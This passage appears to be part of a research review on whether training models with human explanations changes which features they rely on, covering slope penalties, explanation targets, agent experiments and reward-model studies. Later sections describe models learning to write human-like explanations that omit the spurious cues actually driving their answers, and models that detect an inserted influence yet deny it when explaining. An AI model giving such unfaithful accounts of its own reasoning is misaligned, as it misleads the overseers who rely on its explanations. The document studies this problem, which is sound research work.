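where R measures how flexible the set of possible violations is. For 1,000 inputs and 95% confidence, the second term is about 0.05. The explained inputs don't need labels, so they can be much more numerous than the labelled ones. But tanh(10x₂) satisfies the constraint "the slope in x₂ is below 0.001" on every input where x₂ is 1 or −1, including those where x₁ and x₂ differ. The guarantee holds, and the model relies on x₂ anyway. To expose it, the penalty would need inputs with x₂ close to 0, where the slope is 10.

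### Changing the feature instead of measuring the slope

A more direct approach is to make altered copies of the training examples, with x₂ changed and everything else kept the same, including the label. Heo and colleagues treat a human explanation as an instruction about which parts of the input to alter. In the linear model this gives nothing new. If we add random noise with mean zero and variance v to x₂, the expected squared error at a training example becomes

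(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + v·w₂²,

which is the ordinary loss plus the penalty λw₂² with λ = v.

The two methods penalize tanh(10x₂) very differently. The model has a squared error of 4 on a copy with x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 and the label 1, whereas its slope penalty was 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. The copy works because it contains the combination of features missing from the data.

The change has to be big enough. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, x₂ stays close to 1 and the output barely moves. With a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of the copies of a positive example have a negative x₂, and the model gets those wrong. The programmer also has to know how to alter x₂ alone. That is easy when the feature is a column of numbers or a patch in the corner of a picture, but much harder when it is the topic of a film review. Ross and colleagues preferred slopes partly because perturbations need special rules for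 each domain.

Heo and colleagues identify another limit, which appears when there are many irrelevant features. Suppose D irrelevant features each equal the label exactly, and the one relevant feature equals the label plus noise of variance 1/K. Training a linear model on randomly perturbed copies gives the relevant feature a weight of K/(K + D) and each irrelevant feature a weight of 1/(K + D). With K = 10, the relevant feature gets 0.91 of the total weight when there is one irrelevant feature, but 0.10 when there are 90, because the model can average over the 90 perturbed features and their separate perturbations mostly cancel out. This limit doesn't affect our two-feature example, where x₁ predicts the label perfectly, but it might affect a picture with a large background.

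### Targets

When we use the explanation as a target, the model gets a second output. To keep the algebra simple, we treat this output as a number e instead of a sentence. In our example the explanation reports the value of x₁, so "because x₁ is 1" becomes e = 1.

Suppose first that separate parts of the model produce the two outputs. The label depends on parameters θ and the explanation on parameters φ, with independent priors. Writing E for all the explanations, the posterior for the predictor is

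p(θ|X,Y,E) ∝ p(Y|X,θ) p(θ) ∫ p(E|X,φ) p(φ) dφ.

The integral does not contain θ, so it is a constant and drops out, leaving the same posterior as without any explanations. The earlier result for a student with two separate slopes therefore extends to every model of this kind, no matter how many explanations it trains on or how well it learns to write them.

For the explanations to matter, something has to connect θ and φ. It could be a prior that favours similar values for both, but in neural networks it is normally a set of shared hidden units. Let the model have one hidden unit,

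h = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂,

and let both outputs read it, with f = bh for the label and ê = ch for the explanation.

On the labelled examples, e equals x₁ and therefore also x₂. Fitting the explanations requires only that c(a₁ + a₂) = 1, so the explanations, like the labels, don't determine how the unit divides its weight between the features. If we add an unlabelled input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, and a person reports that x₁ is 1, fitting this explanation requires c(a₁ − a₂) = 1. Subtracting one equation from the other gives 2ca₂ = 0, and since c can't be zero, a₂ must be zero. The label output is computed from the same hidden unit, so it must also depend only on x₁, and it predicts 1 for the new input.

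With two hidden units, the model can represent the features separately, with h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂, and output ê = h₁ and f = h₂. This model fits all the labels and all the explanations, including the new one. Given x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, it gives the explanation that x₁ is 1 and predicts −1. It has learned to produce the person's explanation, but its prediction depends entirely on x₂.

The step from one unit to two matches a result in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (2020), which studies linear models that learn k tasks through a shared layer of r units. If r is at least k, the model can reach the best solution for each task independently, and nothing transfers between tasks. Here k is 2, because the label and the explanation are separate tasks. The paper concludes that the shared layer must be small enough to force transfer, but that the tasks interfere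 with each other if it is too small.

That analysis concerns how well a model can fit the tasks. Two units make it possible for the model to ignore the explanation, but whether it does depends on what else training favours. Suppose we apply weight decay to all the weights in both layers and require ê = x₁ on every input. If the label output also uses x₁, one hidden unit can serve both outputs. With an incoming weight a and two outgoing weights of 1/a, the sum of squares is a² + 2/a², which is at least 2.83. If the label output uses x₂ instead, the model needs a second unit, and each unit adds at least 2 to the sum, for a total of at least 4. For w₂ between 0 and 1, the minimum is 2√(2 + 2w₂²), because the smallest sum of squares in a two-layer linear network is twice the sum of the singular values of the matrix it computes.

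| Features behind the label output | Smallest sum of squared weights |
|---|---|
| x₁ only | 2.83 |
| x₁ and x₂ equally | 3.16 |
| x₂ only | 4.00 |

Without explanations, weight decay led to equal weights. With explanations as targets, the model with the lowest weight penalty relies on x₁ alone, because it can reuse the unit it already needs for the explanation. So explanation targets can change what a model relies on even when it has spare capacity.

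The saving disappears if the model already has the features. Suppose earlier training has provided both h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂, and we now train only the weights from the hidden units to the outputs. Weight decay then gives the label output the weights (0.5, 0.5), with or without the explanation target. If explanation training has strengthened the first unit, so that h₁ = 3x₁, the label output's reliance is 0.9 on x₁ and 0.1 on x₂. A pretrained language model presumably represents both the sentiment and the topic of a review before fine-tuning, which is a reason to expect explanation targets to have less effect in such a model than in one that has to learn its features from scratch.

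Evidence from trained networks is also a reason not to treat spare capacity as decisive. *Disentangling Transfer and Interference in Multi-Domain Learning* (2021) reports that larger networks showed more positive transfer between domains and less interference, although the gains in transfer shrank as capacity grew. These networks learned several domains, not labels and explanations, so the result doesn't show which feature a predictor would use. But it does make it hard to assume that a larger network will simply keep its tasks separate.

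A single shared hidden unit cannot be used to force reliance when the model has to generate text. *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) proves that the information a shared layer provides about each task, summed over all tasks, cannot exceed the layer's capacity plus the redundancy between the tasks. If the label and the explanation each report the sign of x₁, both need the same bit, so a layer with a capacity of one bit is enough. A written sentence also contains names, verbs and word order that have little to do with the label. The shared layer must be wide enough to carry these too, and a layer that wide no longer guarantees that the label output uses x₁.

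### Explanations that cannot teach anything

The person in our example said that x₁ was the reason, but did not report its value. This explanation is the same for every training input, so it is almost useless as a target. A network can produce it from a constant term alone, without using any hidden unit or input feature. The explanation loss is then zero and has no further effect on the shared parameters.

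An explanation target therefore has to vary with the feature it names, and that feature has to differ from its rival somewhere in the explained data. In our example, this makes the explanation unnecessary, because one label can replace it. If we have an input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, we could ask for its label, which would fix w₁ − w₂ at 1 in the plain linear model.

This argument is less convincing when features are confounded in one respect but not in another. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, rewarded reinforcement-learning agents for choosing an object that was unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the agents could not tell from the reward which kind of uniqueness mattered. But, as the paper notes, the particular colours and shapes recombined. A green object might be a triangle in one episode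 and a square in the next, so the agents could learn from the explanations which word went with which visible property.

Another way to connect the outputs is to have the model write the explanation ê first and then predict the label from it. If the label output depends only on ê, the explanation plays the same role as the single shared hidden unit. It carries x₁ to the label if training has taught the model to report x₁ on inputs where the features differ. Otherwise the label can still depend on x₂ through ê, as in the version of model B that wrote its explanation first.

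### Inputs

Now let the model read the explanation. Write g for the share of its weight that it gives to x₁ after reading:

f = g·x₁ + (1 − g)·x₂.

A model that correctly uses the sentence "x₁ is the reason" sets g to 1. One that doesn't use the sentence might leave g at 0.5, and one that reverses its meaning sets g to 0. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, they predict 1, 0 and −1. On the training examples x₁ equals x₂, so g cancels out and all three models have the same predictions and loss. The derivative of f with respect to g is x₁ − x₂, which is zero on every example, so gradient descent does not change g.

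The model has to learn what the explanation means from other data. One way is to train it on further tasks in which the features differ. A labelled example with x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, the explanation "x₁ is the reason" and the label 1 would push g towards 1. The training set would also need examples in which x₂ is the reason and the label follows x₂. If every explanation named x₁, the model could learn to always use x₁ and ignore the explanations.

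Pretraining on ordinary text might supply this variety, because people give different reasons in different situations, and what they say next often depends on the reason. A pretrained model could then start fine-tuning with a suitable value of g. In the simple model, fine-tuning on confounded examples would not change that value, since the gradient with respect to g is zero. But in a real network, the parameters that determine g also affect other things, so fine-tuning may change g as a side effect.

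The effect of an explanation depends on whether it names the feature or reports its value. "The reviewer enjoyed it" reports a value, and so does e = x₁. When e is given as an input, it is a third feature that equals the label throughout training. Weight decay then splits the total weight equally among the three features, giving each 1/3. At x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 and e = 1, the model predicts 1/3, which is closer to the right answer than the 0 it predicted without an explanation. This improvement comes from the value the person supplied in e, while the model's reliance on x₁ itself falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

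A model can display an explanation it ignores by copying "x₁ is the reason" from its input to its output, which requires no connection with g. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that agents can more easily ignore an explanation they receive than one they have to predict. The algebra is consistent with this for explanations given as inputs in confounded training, where ignoring them does not increase the training loss.

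### Conditions for each use

The following table collects the conditions under which each method can shift reliance from x₂ to x₁.

| Use | What enters the objective | Path by which reliance can change | Condition | Case in which only the displayed explanation changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, as a slope penalty | The squared slope in x₂ at the training inputs | The penalty acts on the function that computes the label | The function is smooth enough for its slope at those inputs to reflect its behaviour elsewhere | The function is flat at the training inputs, so slope-based attributions give x₂ no importance, but the prediction follows x₂ |
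| Prior, as altered copies | Examples with x₂ changed and the label kept | A model that uses x₂ gets the copies wrong | Someone can change x₂ alone, and by enough to alter the prediction | The changes are too small, so the model looks insensitive to x₂ near the training inputs but still depends on it |
| Target | A loss on the explanation output | The label output shares hidden features with the explanation output | The explanations vary, they cover inputs where x₁ and x₂ differ, and the label output reuses the features learned from them | Separate parameters or spare hidden units let the model report x₁ and predict from x₂ |
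| Target that the model then reads | A loss on the explanation and a loss on the label that follows it | The label depends on the written explanation | The conditions on the explanations of a target hold, and the label output has no way around the explanation | The label output reads x₂ from the original input |
| Input | The label loss alone, with the explanation as something to read | The explanation changes how much weight the model gives to x₁ and x₂ | The model has learned what such explanations mean from data in which the features differ | The model copies the supplied reason and predicts from x₂ |

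## Does training a model to produce explanations change how it decides?

If a language model answers before it explains, the explanation cannot affect that answer. Training on explanations can then change what the model relies on only by changing weights that it also uses to choose the answer.

If the model writes the explanation before the answer, the explanation is an input to the answer as well as a training target. The probability of a label is then a weighted average over every explanation the model might write, similar to the average over retrieved explanations.

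When a model writes an explanation before it answers, a spurious feature can affect the answer by changing the explanation or by changing how the model answers after a given explanation. Suppose a model is judging whether a harmless social media post about a film is offensive. It writes "this post does not imply anything offensive" with probability 0.9 and an accusation with probability 0.1. It then answers "offensive" with probability 0.05 after the denial and 0.95 after the accusation, so the overall probability of "offensive" is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14. Now we add a username to the post. If the username makes the model write the accusation half the time, the probability of "offensive" rises to 0.50. If it leaves the explanations alone but raises the probability of "offensive" after the denial to 0.5, the total is 0.545. The model relies on the username in both cases, but in the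 second it still writes the denial 90% of the time.

Training the model to explain first doesn't automatically prevent either effect. During training, the model reads a person's explanation before it predicts the label. If every offensive post in the training data also contains a username, the explanation and the username both predict the label, so they are confounded. The model can also use the username alone to decide whether to write an accusation or a denial, but it has to use the rest of the post to write a specific accusation, such as "this post implies that women are not competent". So we should expect this training to reduce reliance on the username, though not necessarily to remove it.

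### Agents that learn to describe the odd one out

The largest shift in reliance comes from an experiment that used explanations only as training targets. Lampinen and colleagues trained agents to move around a small two-dimensional room and pick the odd one out of four objects. Each agent's image encoder and memory fed several separate output layers, including one that chose its movements and another that wrote explanations. The agents never received these explanations as input and didn't need any at test time.

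During training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture at once. At test time, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture, while the fourth was not unique in any way, so an agent's choice showed which kind of uniqueness it was using. The training explanations included sentences such as "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped", and each group of agents learned to write about only one of the three properties.

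| Property | Choices without explanations | Choices when the explanations named this property |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.4% | 95.5% |
| Shape | 24.2% | 87.5% |
| Texture | 15.4% | 86.2% |

Without explanations, the agents favoured colour, which is the easiest of the three properties for such networks to learn. With explanations, they followed the property the explanations named more than 85% of the time. These results average only three training runs per condition, but the differences are much larger than the variation between runs. The rewards were the same in every condition, so the explanations must have caused the differences.

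The agents could have learned to write the explanations without changing how they chose. To produce "uniquely green", an agent has to detect that the object is green, but it could work out "uniquely" from the object's shape. Its memory produced 512 numbers at each step, so it had plenty of capacity to handle the two tasks separately. It didn't, which fits the argument that a network learning its features from scratch can save effort by reusing them. In a related task, Lampinen and colleagues found that agents learned to predict the explanations well before they mastered the task. If the same happened here, the agents already had features for the named property while they were learning what to pick.

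Several controls used this related task, in which the correct object was unique in one property and the property varied between episodes. Agents that learned to explain picked correctly 91.3% of the time, compared with 61.9% for the others, over five runs each. In a three-dimensional version the figures were 92.7% and 29.5%, over three runs each. The gains didn't come from having just any extra output to learn:

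- All the two-dimensional agents in the main comparison also had to reconstruct the image they saw, which is a much more detailed target than a sentence. Reconstruction alone was not enough, and agents that explained without reconstructing still did well.
- Sentences drawn at random from all possible explanations had no benefit.
- Sentences that fitted the room but ignored what the agent was doing led to much slower learning, though the agents eventually did about as well.

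The researchers also gave agents the same kind of explanations as inputs. This was no better than giving them no explanations, and it did harm when the agents also had to predict the explanations, presumably because they could copy the input to the output. This experiment compares targets and inputs directly, but it measures how well agents learned a task whose rewards already identified the right property in each episode. The researchers did not report the same comparison for the test that separates colour, shape and texture after confounded training, so we can't conclude that targets are better than inputs at choosing between confounded features.

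In a harder experiment, the property that mattered changed between episodes, and the agents had to discover it. In the first three trials, they could change an object's colour, shape or texture and see whether picking a unique object earned a reward. In the fourth, a different object was unique in each property. Agents trained to predict explanations that named the relevant property succeeded in 96.9% of easy episodes and 90.5% of hard ones, while agents without explanations succeeded about 24% of the time. The explanation targets helped the agents learn to find out which property to rely on, a more flexible skill than a fixed preference for shape.

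These conditions favour learning from explanations. A program wrote every sentence from a template, so the explanations were always correct and used the same few words for the same properties. The agents also saw these sentences many times, with varying combinations of colours, shapes and textures. Human explanations are much less regular, and a pretrained language model already has features for most of what they mention.

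### Explaining after the answer

Hase and Bansal's review found no gains in task performance from training language models to produce free-text explanations, but this result does not show whether the training changed what the models rely on.

Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022; a different Ross from the one who penalised slopes), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested this with examples that models tend to get wrong if they rely on spurious features. They fine-tuned six pretrained models from the T5, BART and GPT-2 families, with 140 to 774 million parameters, to give a label and then a written reason. They put the label first because Schuff and colleagues had found that this order gave better task performance. Each model trained on two copies of every example, one with the label alone and one with the label and the reason.

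For natural language inference, they used between 1,000 and 100,000 examples with e-SNLI explanations and repeated each comparison with five random seeds. They then tested the models on three kinds of difficult example:

- HANS contains sentence pairs that share most of their words although the first sentence may not entail the second.
- CAD contains pairs that people have edited so that the correct label changes.
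- The "hard" subsets come from the ordinary test set and contain examples on which common shortcuts fail. One could be a pair that contains "sleeping" but is not a contradiction.

With little training data, learning to write reasons usually made the BART and GPT-2 models more robust. The table shows the results for the larger BART model after training on 1,000 examples. The shuffled control pairs each example with a reason from a different example.

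| Test | Accuracy with labels only | Change with matching reasons | Change with shuffled reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 84.6% | +1.1 | −0.6 |
| CAD | 71.2% | +1.8 | −2.1 |
| HANS | 50.2% | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| Hard subset | 73.8% | +2.0 | −2.5 |

The content of the reasons clearly mattered on three of the four tests. But the gains are small, and the 2.0-point gain on the hard subset has a standard error of 0.9. The model also improved by 1.1 points on ordinary examples, so part of the gain on the hard subset may come from getting better at the task overall. On HANS, the model stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing, and shuffled reasons helped at least as much as matching ones.

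With more training data, learning to write reasons often made the models less robust. Every model except the larger BART got worse on the hard subsets, and the smaller BART also got worse on HANS. The two T5 models did worse on HANS at every data size, although the larger one had a smaller performance gap between easy and hard cases when trained on at least 5,000 examples. Within each family, the larger model generally gained more robustness or lost less.

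The results also depend on the choice of test. Across all the natural language inference experiments, the changes on CAD and HANS had a correlation of only 0.27, so a researcher who used only CAD could easily reach a different conclusion from one who used only HANS.

Ross and colleagues found a weaker and less consistent pattern on commonsense multiple-choice questions, where most changes on the hard subset were no larger than their standard errors. They also compared reasons for the correct answer with reasons against the wrong ones. For a question about where to get a dog, one annotator's reason for "pet store" is that such shops sell animals, and the reasons against the other options include that dogs in parks are strays. When the larger BART model was trained on 1,000 examples, reasons for the correct answer raised accuracy on hard questions by 2.2 points, while reasons against the wrong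 answers lowered it by 3.7. Shortening the negative reasons reduced the loss to 1.7 points. The medium-sized GPT-2 model gained slightly from both kinds and most from a combination of them, so no one style of explanation was best for every model.

### Explaining before the answer

In *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) put the explanation before the answer and controlled the spurious feature directly. They used four tasks with two labels each: checking a factual claim (the CREAK dataset), deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis (e-SNLI), choosing the more sensible of two sentences (ComVE), and detecting offensive posts (SBIC).

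For each task, they selected 1,000 training examples so that a certain cue was present in all 500 with one label and absent from all 500 with the other. The cue might be that the text was longer than the median, that its first verb was in the present tense, or that its first noun was plural. For a fourth cue, an algorithm sorted the texts into two groups, and the cue was belonging to one of them, which a person would find hard to notice. The 500 test examples came from the original data without this selection.

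The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 Davinci, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, either on labels alone or on explanations followed by labels. They measured its accuracy and the correlation between its predictions and the cue. A correlation of 1 means the prediction always follows the cue, and 0 means the two are unrelated. The figures below for planted cues are averages over the four cues.

| Task | No planted cue, labels only | No planted cue, explanation first | Planted cue, labels only | Planted cue, explanation first | Correlation with cue, labels only | Correlation with cue, explanation first |
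|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE | 97.0% | 95.6% | 91.9% | 91.7% | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| CREAK | 84.2% | 85.0% | 69.1% | 79.1% | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| e-SNLI | 91.6% | 89.2% | 71.4% | 84.4% | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| SBIC | 79.0% | 75.0% | 68.4% | 70.8% | 0.37 | 0.29 |

When a cue was planted, training a model to produce explanations raised accuracy by 10 points on CREAK and 13 on e-SNLI, and predictions followed the cue much less. Without the cue, this training made little difference or lowered accuracy slightly, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown the benefit.

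Ludan and colleagues report that the average correlation across the four tasks fell from 0.384 to 0.167. Their average for SBIC with explanations is 0.161, but the four results they list for it average 0.287. With the listed results, the overall correlation still falls by roughly half, from about 0.39 to 0.20.

The correlation is only an indirect measure of reliance, because the researchers did not change the cue within a text while keeping the rest fixed. A low correlation can also mean that the model predicts poorly. When T5-base, a much smaller model, learned to explain before answering on e-SNLI with a planted cue, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.25, but accuracy also fell from 68.2% to 45.2%, which is worse than guessing. Poor prediction can't explain the results on CREAK and e-SNLI in the table, where the correlation fell while accuracy rose.

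Ludan and colleagues tested whether the content of the explanations mattered by giving each training example an explanation from another example with the same label. For three of the cues on CREAK and e-SNLI, these mismatched explanations improved accuracy by an average of 2.85 points over labels alone, compared with 10.25 points for the correct explanations. They suggest that even an irrelevant explanation might distract the model from the cue, but they did not test this.

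The average correlations for this control, which used mismatched explanations, are misleading because negative values for one cue partly cancelled positive values for the others. The averages were 0.12 on CREAK and 0.13 on e-SNLI, lower than the 0.25 and 0.19 for correct explanations. But for the cue based on groups of similar texts, the correlations were −0.43 and −0.30, so the predictions tended to go against the cue. Averaging the absolute values gives 0.40 and 0.34, well above the averages for correct explanations.

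Explanations that GPT-3 wrote itself worked almost as well as human ones. The researchers started with ten human explanations and had the model write the rest, giving it the correct label each time. Fine-tuning on these explanations raised accuracy by 8.3 points on CREAK and 10.1 on e-SNLI, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for human explanations. The benefit therefore seems to depend more on whether an explanation is relevant to its example than on whether a person wrote it. The result also suggests that the pretrained model already had much of the necessary knowledge, and that writing explanations led the model to use it.

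A few ordinary labels can provide some of the same benefit. The researchers prompted the e-SNLI models they had trained on labels and planted cues with ten labelled examples in which the cue and the label were not linked. Average accuracy rose from 71.4% to 79.8%. When these ten examples also had explanations, it rose only to 74.4%. Fine-tuning on 1,000 explanations gave 84.4%, but collecting them takes much more work than labelling ten examples that break the link.

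### Why the results differ

The most obvious difference between these two language studies is the order of the answer and the explanation, but neither study varied the order alone. Writing the explanation first can't be necessary for a large effect, since the odd-one-out agents never read their explanations. Writing it first may still help language models, which need a connection between the explanation and the answer and may not form one through shared weights alone.

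The strength of the spurious correlation probably matters too. Ludan and colleagues varied it on e-SNLI by adding examples in which the cue appeared with the other label. Explanations helped only when the correlation between the cue and the label was above about 0.8. They lowered accuracy by 2.4 points when there was no planted cue and raised it by 18.6 points when the correlation was perfect. Shortcuts in ordinary datasets have many exceptions, which can teach a model that a shortcut is unreliable. The explanation then has less to add, while the model still has to use some of its training to learn to write it.

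This may also be why more data had opposite effects. A larger ordinary training set contains more exceptions to each shortcut, but if the cue perfectly predicts the label, there are no exceptions and more data only gives the model more opportunity to learn the cue. Ludan and colleagues tested this on ComVE and SBIC with the length and present-tense cues. With 1,000 training examples, models trained on labels alone were on average 1.0 point more accurate than those trained to explain, but with 4,000 they were 8.4 points less accurate.

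However, cue strength doesn't fully explain the results. When the researchers increased the training data on e-SNLI from 1,000 to 4,000 examples at several cue strengths, the average advantage of explanations grew from 4.5 to 6.7 points. We might have expected it to shrink wherever the training data contained exceptions, based on the account above.

Model size is another likely reason. Without a planted cue, learning to explain lowered accuracy by 1.75 points on average for GPT-3 Davinci, but by 13.2 points for Ada, the smallest GPT-3 model in the study. With planted cues, learning to explain reduced Ada's correlation with the cue from 0.73 to 0.61 and raised its accuracy by only 1.8 points. Ada has 2.7 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the largest model that Ross and colleagues used. If small models struggle to write good explanations, training them to do so may interfere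 with the task without giving them useful features. Modern language models write much better explanations than any of these, so the loss of accuracy may now matter less.

### Reward models that have to give reasons

More recent work applies the same idea to reward models, which judge the answers of other language models. Developers use these judgments to train those models, so a reward model that prefers long or well-formatted answers can pass on that preference. A generative reward model writes its reasons before it gives a verdict, but developers usually reward it for choosing the answer that people preferred, whatever reasons it gives.

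In the Alibaba paper *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also reward a model for giving the same reasons as people. They use a language model to split each annotator's explanation into separate points. In one example, a user asks for advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. The annotator prefers the second of two answers and makes four points, including that the first answer leaves out the product's name and goes over the limit. OpenAI's o3-mini also preferred the second answer, but its reasons were the emoji and the clear labels, and it made none of the annotator's points. A larger model, o3, made three of them.

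In training, another language model matches the reward model's reasons with the human ones, allowing each reason to match at most once. The score depends on how many human points the reward model finds and how early it lists them. Suppose the annotator made four points, and the first and third reasons in the model's list match two of them. At the first reason, one out of one matches, and at the third, two out of three do. The score is the sum of these fractions divided by the annotator's four points, (1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. It would be 0.50 if the first and second reasons matched instead. The researchers set the score to 0 if the verdict is wrong.

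They compared this method with training on verdicts alone, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. The last two rows of the table show the average share of human points each model found on two sets of examples.

| Measure | Before this training | Verdict only | Reasons and verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench accuracy | – | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| JudgeBench accuracy | – | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| Human points found, general tasks | 25% | 21% | 37% |
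| Human points found, creative writing | 24% | 17% | 25% |

The two training methods earned nearly identical rewards for correct verdicts during training, but the resulting models gave different verdicts on new examples. This is evidence that the reasons affected how the model judges as well as what it writes. RM-Bench is also useful here because it includes comparisons designed to reveal a bias towards style. The researchers then used each reward model to train another language model. The language model trained with the reward model that had learned from reasons scored 69.1% on creative writing in the benchmark Arena Hard v2, compared with 62.0% for the other. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

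Much of the other evidence concerns the reasons the model writes. After training on verdicts alone, the model praised one answer without comparing it to the other in 62% of its reasons, up from 18% before training. When training also rewarded the reasons, it almost never did this. Wang and colleagues interpret the worse reasons as a sign that the model had come to rely on superficial cues. They may be right, but a model can judge by length and still write a careful comparison, or judge soundly and explain its verdict badly. A direct test would be to lengthen the worse answer without improving it, or add emoji to it, and check whether the verdict changes.

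The researchers also tried rewarding the reasons alone, and the model began to give verdicts inconsistent with its reasoning. Multiplying the scores for the reasons and the verdict rewards the model for getting both right, but only the verdict score penalizes a failed shortcut. If the longer answer were better in every training example, a model could list all the human reasons, choose the longer answer, and receive the full reward.

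Scoring reasons is also difficult. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewards a model for writing critiques similar to human ones. The similarity score was 85.71% accurate as a training signal, and the paper attributes weaker performance and unstable training to the score's errors. It describes this kind of supervision as a way to align reward modelling with causality, and cites as important evidence that the trained models use different words in their critiques. But a model's wording could change without any change in how it reaches its verdict.

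High-quality human critiques are also expensive, so *EnGRICH* (2026) extracts general criteria from them that can apply to examples for which people gave only a preference. A separate model, the Meta-Critic, uses these criteria to reward individual parts of a critique and to guide the reward model towards better critiques. In Hase and Bansal's terms, the Meta-Critic acts as a learned interpretation function, since it turns explanations of some examples into training signals for others. The paper reports consistent improvements on seven reward-model benchmarks, and the reward model doesn't need the Meta-Critic after training.

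## When does explanation training change only what the model says?

Annotators explain why a label is right, so they rarely mention the spurious features that a model may be using. A model trained on their explanations can learn to leave such a feature out of its own explanations while still using it to choose the label.

The numbers in this example are invented. A model sorts reviews into positive and negative and gives a reason after each answer. Researchers take 1,000 reviews, change only the topic, from films to restaurants or the reverse, and count how many predictions change. They then train the model on human explanations, 5% of which mention the topic, and repeat the test.

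| Invented results | Predictions that change with the topic | Explanations that mention the topic |
|---|---|---|
| Before explanation training | 80% | 70% |
| After explanation training | 80% | 5% |

Before training, only 300 explanations leave out the topic, so at least 500 of the 800 predictions that depend on the topic come with an explanation that mentions it. After training, at most 50 do. The new explanations sound more like human ones but are much less faithful. If training had also cut the share of predictions that depend on the topic (the first column) to 5%, the same explanations could have been accurate. We therefore can't tell by reading the explanations whether training changed what the model relies on.

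The training loss is lower for the new explanations. If we score only whether each explanation mentions the topic, and people mention it 5% of the time while the model does so 70% of the time, the average loss is −0.05 ln 0.70 − 0.95 ln 0.30, or about 1.16. It falls to about 0.20 if the model also mentions the topic 5% of the time. As long as topic predicts the labels in the training data, the model can make this change without changing any predictions. Training may still change its decisions through shared weights, as it did for the odd-one-out agents.

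### Reasons for the label and reports of behaviour

Human explanations are the same whichever model trains on them. Training the earlier models A and B to write "the reviewer enjoyed it" makes A's explanations more faithful, because A relies on sentiment, but makes B's less faithful, because B relies on topic.

Researchers can instead build the target from the model's own behaviour. They change or remove a cue, see whether the prediction changes, and train the model to mention the cue if it does and omit it if it doesn't. Training on human reasons, by contrast, pushes the model to mention whatever people mention, whether or not it affects the prediction. In the invented example, a perfect report would mention the topic for exactly the 800 reviews where it matters, but flipping the topic would still change 80% of predictions.

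A target based on behaviour has to change when the model does. If B stopped relying on topic, the correct report would no longer mention it. A model can therefore make M equal I either by reporting the influence or by no longer being influenced. Which of these the training encourages depends largely on whether it adjusts the decision or only the explanation.

### Better reasons for pictures

*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used reasons for the label as training targets. A model sees a picture and a message, such as "Make coffee at home", and decides whether the picture is persuasive. Untrained models often took a shortcut and treated anything related to the message as persuasive. One model called a picture of a kitchen persuasive, citing the coffee machine in it, although human raters had found the picture unpersuasive.

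The researchers trained four models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma-3-4B, on 823 labelled pictures with about 5,700 rationales for each model. Larger models, prompted for different kinds of evidence, wrote the rationales after seeing the correct label. Like human explanations, these rationales justify the label and contain no information about what the model being trained relies on.

Lee and colleagues then used language models to judge whether the picture supported each rationale and whether the rationale implied the model's decision. For a third test, they turned the rationale into an instruction to weaken the evidence it cited, and an image-editing model altered the picture. A decision passed this sensitivity test if the model then gave its original answer a lower probability. The table averages results over the four models and five random seeds. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy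 on persuasive pictures and the accuracy on unpersuasive ones, so guessing scores 50%.

| Measure | Untrained, rationale first | Rewarded for correct answers only | Trained on rationales and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 56.5% | 65.8% | 74.5% |
| Rationale supported by the picture | 61.5% | 67.6% | 79.3% |
| Rationale implies the decision | 90.3% | 91.8% | 99.1% |
| Decision sensitive to the cited evidence | 75.1% | 59.2% | 65.7% |

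Balanced accuracy rose by 18 points, so the decisions did change. However, training on labels alone gave 73.3%, so the labels could account for almost all of the improvement. Rationale training produced the best rationales by the first two tests, but the untrained models' decisions were more sensitive to the evidence they cited. Gemma's sensitivity, though, rose from 63.4% to 69.3% with training.

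Lower sensitivity may not mean that a model relies less on the right features. Each edit targets whatever the rationale mentions, so the score can fall because the rationale changed, even if the decision process didn't. Lee and colleagues suggest that the larger models' rationales taught the smaller ones to cite less important details along with the decisive ones. If so, the training made the explanations fuller, but the most important evidence became a smaller share of them.

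The trained models also reacted less to edits in general. As a control, the researchers made visible changes meant not to affect the picture's persuasiveness. These passed the sensitivity test 54.4% of the time for untrained models and 46.7% for models trained on rationales. Subtracting these control rates leaves 20.7 and 19.0 points, so the gap shrinks from 9.4 points to 1.7. To find out whether training changed what the models relied on, we would need to test every model on the same edits, such as removing the coffee machine from the kitchen, and compare how their predictions change.

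### Recognising an influence without reporting it

Cheah and colleagues (2026) built their training targets from measured behaviour. They inserted either a random word or an opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", into questions for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They then compared each model's answers with and without the insertion to see whether it changed them.

The researchers first trained the models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked directly whether the insertion had changed their decision. The paper reports that the correlation between predicted and actual influence rose from near zero to over 0.66. But when the researchers asked these models to explain their decisions, they still did not mention the influences they had learned to detect. They often gave generic explanations or denied that the inserted word had any effect.

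The size of the improvement is uncertain. The text's figures for inserted opinions are identical to results from a later experiment that rewarded explanations. In the table for the yes-or-no training, Qwen's correlations are 0.55 for random words and 0.59 for opinions. Llama's exceed 0.6 only when it was trained on one kind of insertion and tested on the other, so some rows may be in the wrong order.

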